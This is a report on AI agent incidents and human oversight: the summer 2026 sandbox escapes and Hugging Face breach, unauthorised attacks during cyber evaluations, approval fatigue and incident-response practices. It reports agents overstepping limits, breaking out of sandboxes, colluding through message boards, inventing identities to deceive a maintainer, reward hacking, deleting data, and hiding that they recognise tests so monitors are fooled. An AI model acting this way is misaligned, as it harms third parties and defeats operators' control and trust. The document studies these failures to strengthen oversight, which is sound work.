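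Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) may have more practical influence than any of these authors, because it is the lead GDPR supervisor for many of the largest technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of supervising AI and includes chapters on data minimisation and automated decisions. In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the regulator expects more cases involving agents. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, the regulator said it had been talking in recent weeks with a number of global companies about agents and the training of related models. Such talks can change a product's default settings for everyone who uses it, including employers who have not read the guidance.

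## Harm without an attacker

The travel assistant's false record that Daniel had cancer did not result from an attack, and agents can do far more damage unprompted. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broke into outside systems or tried to deceive real people without being told to.

### Misreadings, loopholes and overreach

An agent can misunderstand its instructions. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent treated the request as an order to buy and spent about $31 on a dozen, including delivery and fees, without checking with him first.

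In specification gaming, an agent meets its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking when a model does it to score well in training or tests. It also occurs in released products. Programmers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes wrote code that passed their tests but left the fault in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not detect the model's tendency to reward hack until late in training.

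An agent overreaches when it goes past a limit that it has information about. It has that information if the limit appeared in the text the model processed, or if the model mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This doesn't require the model to be conscious. For example, the Replit agent erased a live database after its user had told it to make no changes.

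Each cause needs a different remedy. Fowler would have saved $31 if the agent had asked before buying, but asking wouldn't have helped the programmers, who needed a better way to check that the fault was gone. Clearer instructions do little to prevent overreach, since the Replit agent already had a clear instruction. The operator has to make the action impossible, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions.

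### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They could still fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network.

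The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package store. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access around that time. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders directing the response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

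By the next day the agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. Some of them reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, took administrator control of a server cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for the attack. The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

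Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, contacted the FBI and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and almost eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents using a message board.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most took part anyway because they thought it would help the group, but a few refused. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on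 AI agents to read them, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. According to METR, they had already found a way to produce the flags and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they assumed it would also check how they had obtained the flags. If so, they broke into another company's systems mostly to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

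OpenAI has since removed the package store from that research environment and strengthened its sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task appears broken.

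### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In each case, the agent had to find a flag on a machine in a fictional company's network. The prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left internet access open. The prompts didn't say which systems the agent could attack.

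In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

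The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic missed it for about three months. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. In August it discovered a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. A wider search, starting from about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

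Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge is solvable, monitor runs as they happen, and phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, an agent may find that "You do not have internet access" is false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

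### AISI's tests on the open internet

AISI, the UK government body that tests advanced models, set agents to attack simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July 2026.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Other agents found and reused accounts that this kind of activity had left behind. AISI hasn't identified any resulting harm in its investigation, but it acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented harm.

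AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI is now adding live monitoring of evaluations, restricting internet access in its cyber tests and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

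### Whether the tests or the models were at fault

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack and called the FBI before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. That doesn't fit some commentators' suspicion of a publicity stunt, which was reported by Out-Law, a legal news service.

A more serious argument is that the people who set up the tests were to blame. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that they had no internet access and instructed to break into something, and tests of this kind often contain realistic detail. No outsider would have been harmed if someone had closed the internet connection.

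OpenAI's evidence supports part of this view. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many of them were probably impossible. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions.

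Anthropic changed its mind in September, however, and now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual tool results to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that was trying to win. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and identifies a second fault, recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

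Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to think it would have stopped Mythos 5.

AISI's runs allow only a rough comparison of models in similar conditions, because most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Some prompts wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed without going beyond the task, which may have encouraged the behaviour. But AISI says that agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to succeed as intended.

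The evidence partly supports both views. The configuration largely determined whether an agent could reach outsiders, and the model's conduct determined whether it then attacked them. At OpenAI, the agents could reach outsiders partly because they broke through the network controls themselves. Blaming configuration also assumes that a developer can find every mistake before an agent does, which three capable organisations failed to do in the same few months.

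The models' conduct also has human causes. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could cheat on. To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training did nothing as severe. OpenAI likewise found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

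Anthropic believes such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic may well be right about break-ins, but the Replit incident happened in ordinary use, to someone who had only asked for help with an app.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models have done better in later tests. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

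Anthropic also tested models on tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, and in a situation inspired by part of the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 was the most likely of the tested models to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. Anthropic finds the newer models' behaviour concerning, but says that uncertainty about its test design makes it hard to know how concerning the 30% rate is.

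Good results are also hard to interpret, because models can often tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its score is weak evidence of what it will do for a customer. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who looks only for open remarks would miss most cases. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests may appear harmless during evaluation and act differently once in use.

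A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In the summer incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. That environment was in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what the models would do on the real internet. When Anthropic ran new monitoring software over the Mythos 5 transcript, the software raised no alarm because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

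Testers could partly avoid the problem by studying records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. They could also change one piece of evidence at a time and see whether the model's actions change, as Anthropic did with the incident transcripts. Neither method can show in advance how a new model will behave in a situation nobody has thought to examine. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, which was roughly what Mythos 5 faced.

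### What counts as a control incident

US agencies responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

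The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, although most writing about AI uses superintelligence to mean a system far more capable than people. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition. President Trump signed the order the same day he and several companies signed a set of voluntary commitments on AI.

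The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The operator's limits may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects no outsider. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. AISI reported an earlier case that probably qualifies. In a misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, but did no damage.

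US law defines a cyber security incident mainly as harm, or threatened harm, done without lawful authority to information or an information system. The definition also covers violations of law and security policies. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that a control incident starts with an AI system, while a cyber security incident happens to a computer system or information. One event can be both. The table applies the two definitions to four cases.

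| Case | Control incident? | Cyber security incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email gets an agent to delete files | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's server to finish its task | Yes | Yes, for that company |
| An agent makes a large payment that its operator had not allowed | Yes, unless someone tricked it into paying | Not necessarily |
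| An operator tells an agent to attack a competitor | No, because the operator directed it | Yes |

The payment shows why the new term is useful. An agent with valid access to a bank account may make such a payment without damaging data or breaking into anything, so a security team might not record it as an incident. Anthropic described a similar gap to NIST earlier in the year, using its example of an agent that passed messages through calendar invitations.

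The definition still leaves room for dispute. Fowler's eggs were an unauthorised transaction, but $31 is hardly significant. In Anthropic's tests, the operator had told the models to attack something and had set no explicit limits, so one could argue that they followed instructions. But the definition includes the word "implicit", and Anthropic plainly didn't intend an attack on a real company. At OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO". The second agent was neither the operator nor, in any ordinary sense, an adversary, so the action still seems uninstructed.

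Treating actions caused by prompt injection as instructed can make an incident hard to classify quickly. An investigator who finds deleted files may not know for weeks whether a hidden instruction caused the deletion. The operator needs to stop the agent in either case, so it would be safer to begin the response to a control incident at once and classify the incident later.

### The ten practices

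The agencies group the practices by stage.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit the harm and stop the agents. |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before letting agents resume. |
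| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The headings are too general to be concrete controls, but some of the measures under them pass the test. The first practice includes limiting agents' network access, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. An auditor could inspect the settings and try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. If Anthropic's testing partner had followed this advice, the Claude models could not have accessed the internet freely. The same practice includes giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. An auditor could check this by reading the prompts, and those in all four Anthropic incidents would have failed.

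Other measures address what happened at OpenAI. They include using infrastructure only once where possible, so that agents find no notes from earlier runs, and restricting communication between agents to intended channels. The agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to design their controls accordingly, whereas OpenAI had assumed that its package store was safe to share.

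Some of the advice is much vaguer. "Abide by good engineering practices" is not specific enough for anyone to tell whether an organisation has complied. The agencies say organisations should run drills, but not how often. They also say organisations should be able to stop an agent "rapidly", which could mean seconds or hours, whereas an inspector could check compliance with OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, so each organisation must devise its own, and two firms could rate the same break-in differently.

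The technical controls also omit an easy precaution, confirming that a task is solvable, although OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all identified impossible or apparently impossible tasks as a contributor to what their agents did. Anthropic's rules for outside testers include this check and are more precise than the government's in several respects. But they apply only to organisations that test Anthropic's models, while the agencies' document is meant for the whole industry.

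### What the practices offer to outsiders

A common complaint is that voluntary practices like these serve the developer better than the people whose systems its agents attack. The summer's events give this complaint some support. Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion itself, and two of the companies that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, in at least one case months later. Open-source maintainers who argued with AISI's agent had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

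NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to coordinate with affected parties (the eighth practice) and to set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents and send information (the second). Reporting comes last in the document, but the agencies say that organisations should consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so the order does not justify leaving victims until the end. Anthropic and AISI had already done some of this. Three days after it found the first three incidents, Anthropic notified the companies it could reach. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

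The complaint is still partly right, because the practices are voluntary and give a victim no right to notice, help or compensation. A reporting channel is also useful only to someone who knows whose agent caused the damage. Hugging Face spent several days investigating an intruder it couldn't identify, so it would not have known to report the intrusion through OpenAI's channel. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents only after OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Operators could shorten that delay by logging every outside system their agents contact and searching those logs whenever one of the companies contacted discloses an attack.

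## Human approval, supervision and traceability

Nobody approved the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody was watching AISI's evaluation as it ran. The Canadian guide, the AEPD's guidance and the six agencies' guidance all recommend some form of human control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and products, lists 15 production systems that already pause an agent to ask a person for permission. Whether this prevents any harm depends on when the person steps in and what they can see at that moment.

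### What each form of oversight can prevent

Human approval requires the agent to get a person's permission before it takes an action. This can prevent harm done in one quick step, such as an £80,000 payment to a thief. It works less well when harm builds up from steps that each look routine, because the person judges one request at a time. Someone could approve every step of the ransomware attack described earlier without realising the harm they do together.

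Under live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. This suits gradual harm, such as an agent copying customer records one by one, but it is too slow for an agent that can empty a database in seconds, as Replit's did. The stop command also has to work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

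Reviewing an agent's action afterwards cannot prevent it, but it can limit the damage. For example, a reviewer can restore a deleted file or reject faulty code before customers receive it.

In practice, people mix these forms. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers watched agents and reviewed their work, but they also set limits before starting and planned the work with the agent. Agreeing on a plan is a kind of approval that covers many actions at once.

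### Why reversibility matters more than frequency

It is tempting to require approval for whatever an agent does most often, since most of its errors will probably occur there. A short calculation shows why that is a mistake. Suppose a share *p* of some type of action is harmful, the reviewer misses a share *m* of the harmful ones, each miss costs *L* after any repair, and each review costs *c*. Asking for approval is worthwhile if

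*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > *c*

If the agent takes the action *n* times a day, *n* multiplies both sides and cancels out.

For example, if a reviewer earns £30 an hour, a 30-second review costs 25p. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 60% of them. A bad edit to a draft contract might cost £2 to fix if the harness has saved the previous version, so reviewing an edit saves 1.2p on average. Reviewing a £5,000 payment that the bank can't recover saves £30 on average. The operator should therefore review the payments but not the edits, even if the agent makes 500 edits for every payment. Frequency matters indirectly, because people who answer many requests tend to miss more, which raises *m*.

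Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% could not be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. The share would probably be higher for an agent in a payments office.

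Whether an action can be reversed also depends on its context. An operator can reverse a deletion only if there is a backup. Reading a salary file changes nothing, but if the agent then sends the contents to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure. Operators therefore have to classify actions by whether they can be reversed in their own systems, and cannot rely on a list of dangerous commands copied from elsewhere.

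### Four conditions for approval to work

Human approval prevents harm only if the reviewer sees the action, understands it, has time to consider it and is willing to refuse it. There is evidence that each of these conditions can fail.

Many people use agents without seeing approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, identifies automatic approval as a factor in 80 of them. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

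Those who do see a request may not understand what it will do. In 31 of the same reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default. People tend to overstate their good habits in surveys, so careful reading is probably less common than this.

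Plain language doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised a browser agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

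Reviewers also have little time to check each action. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group that had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each. That is enough time to read a sentence about a $12 insurance policy, but not to check an unfamiliar command. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

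The remaining condition, willingness to refuse, is the hardest to measure. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but this doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a plainly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

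The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

People did much better in Yan's study, where the group asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. This is probably partly because Yan described each action in plain words and more than a third of the actions gave a reason to refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Harmful actions are presumably rare in real work too, so the lower figure is more worrying. Of the same group in Yan's study, only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which some may have welcomed.

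Automation bias, like fatigue, can lead people to approve actions they should refuse. It is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more as a recommendation gets harder to check. The radiologists could examine the images themselves, but someone approving one step in a long task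 usually can't check the recommendation as easily.

### Watching agents and checking their work

Live supervision did fairly well in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web designs that manipulate users. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator. Supervisors avoided harmful default settings, such as a box already ticked to share data, 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. But when a site misled users into thinking they had to register, supervisors avoided registering only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people working alone. Supervisors tended to focus on the agent's path and overlook what was around it. Only about 11 people did each task alone and 11 as supervisors, and the supervisors watched a recording of the agent, so the direction of these results is more informative than the percentages.

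Experienced users of Claude Code appear to move from approving actions towards supervising the agent. They let it run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, and the figures don't measure how many harmful actions they missed.

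*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers review an agent's code after it is written. The researchers gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six small tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the supplied checks. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

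Participants readily found the problem when a check failed visibly. Faults that trigger no warning are the main danger, and some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 17% for beginners, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Operators should therefore choose reviewers who know the underlying work, even if they have rarely used the agent.

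Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with this screen than with the ordinary record of steps, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### The cost of reviewing 2,000 actions a day

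Suppose an operator's agents take 2,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each approval request. Sending 5% of the actions for approval produces 100 requests a day, which take 50 minutes to review. If the operator picks that 5% at random, the reviewer will see a harmful action only about once every two days, however careful they are.

A sensible operator would send the riskiest-looking actions for review first. The table's figures for how many of the ten harmful actions each share would then include are assumptions. The table compares a reviewer who misses 40% of the harmful actions they review, roughly the rate for Yan's group that reviewed every action, with one who misses 86%, the rate for Anthropic's testers.

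| Share sent for approval | Requests | Time | Harmful actions among them (assumed) | Stopped if the reviewer misses 40% | Stopped if the reviewer misses 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 minutes | 6 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 100 | 50 minutes | 8 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 10 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

An attentive reviewer who spends ten minutes on 20 requests stops more harm than inattentive reviewers do in almost 17 hours. Attention falls as requests pile up, so sending a larger share of requests for review may reduce protection. The operator could instead use the same 50 minutes to review 20 requests for two and a half minutes each. Even in the best case in the table, four harmful actions get through each day, so the operator also needs other controls, such as narrow permissions and backups.

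### Fewer requests, firmer limits and automatic checks

Defenders of approval can accept most of this evidence and reply that operators use approval badly. The usual proposal is to require it only for high-impact actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate in which fixed rules first block actions that are never acceptable, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. Some evidence suggests that people would take such decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests, and 76.6% of practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said that they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully.

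Yan's study, however, found no benefit from showing people fewer approval requests. A second group received ten requests instead of 18 because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. The ten included all seven actions that nobody had asked for, yet this group blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the group that saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) modelled longer sessions under assumed rates of fatigue and concluded that reducing the number of requests helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones.

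The agent should not decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators must make that decision. The researcher's inbox shows why, since her instruction to confirm was only text for the model to interpret, and evidently nothing in the harness enforced it. A hijacked agent could also describe a dangerous action as routine or claim that the user had requested it.

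Letting individual users set the limits also has problems. Yan's third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them, and the group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups. But the few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without further effort from anyone, so user fatigue could not affect them.

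Another approach is to have software check every action and involve a person only when it finds a problem. Anthropic's auto mode sends each tool call to a separate model, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user to approve individual actions. The automatic check stopped 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had faced.

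Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers had refused only six. Requiring both the check and a tired person to allow every command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check would block safe ones. In a separate test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, the check still missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

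Whichever design an operator chooses, it can test whether reviewers properly check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also proposes planting test proposals that contain a significant error, which the system blocks before they can take effect. The planted proposals would make a good control, because an auditor could ask what share of them reviewers caught. They might also improve the reviewing. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the gain.

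### Why it is hard to say what caused an action

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards depends on traceability, the ability to work out what the agent did, what led to it and who authorised it. The six agencies describe a case in which several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment. Suppose one of Maria's purchasing agents takes a supplier's old account number from an outdated web page, a second accepts it when matching it to an invoice, and a third sends the money as instructed. Each agent's log shows a correctly completed task. An investigator has to join the three logs to find the error, and even then could reasonably blame the web page, the agent that trusted it, or the developer who left out a check.

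Running the task again may not show why the agents paid the wrong account. The same request can lead to different actions because the model's output involves chance, or because a website or other text in the model's input has changed. If the agents pay the right account the second time, the investigator learns little about the first payment. The investigator learns more by saving the original input, rerunning it many times and changing one item at a time, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 transcript.

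Logs can be enormous, partly because a harness sends the model the accumulated text at every step. If a task has 100 steps and each adds one page, a log that stores the full input each time will hold 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pages, although only 100 of them are different. Storing each page once, with its place in the sequence, would preserve the same information. Long logs are also hard for people to read, and METR's investigators relied on AI agents to get through the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Logs can also have gaps, since an outside tool can do things that the operator's monitoring doesn't cover.

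The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. They want operators to keep human-readable records of the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved, and to log changes to identities and privileges. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, because a hijacked agent could erase the evidence. The agencies also want logs to include the model's reasoning, and want systems to flag when the model's actions differ from what it wrote it would do. This comparison matters because a language model's written explanation may not match the process that produced the action.

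### When an official has to explain a decision

Traceability matters most when someone is entitled to an explanation. Suppose a council uses three agents to process applications for emergency housing grants. One extracts each applicant's income from bank statements, another applies the eligibility rules, and a third sends the decision. Grace applies, is refused, and asks the official in charge why. "The system found you ineligible" would give her nothing to check or dispute. To answer properly, the official needs a record that covers the following points.

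| What the official must explain | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| The facts behind the refusal | Each figure used, with the document and page it came from |
| The rule that the council applied | The wording in force on that day |
| How the software reached the result | The model version, standing instructions, tool results and messages between agents |
| Who authorised the agents to act | The chain of permissions from a named official to each agent |
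| Whether a person made the decision | Who reviewed it, what they saw, how long they took and what they changed |

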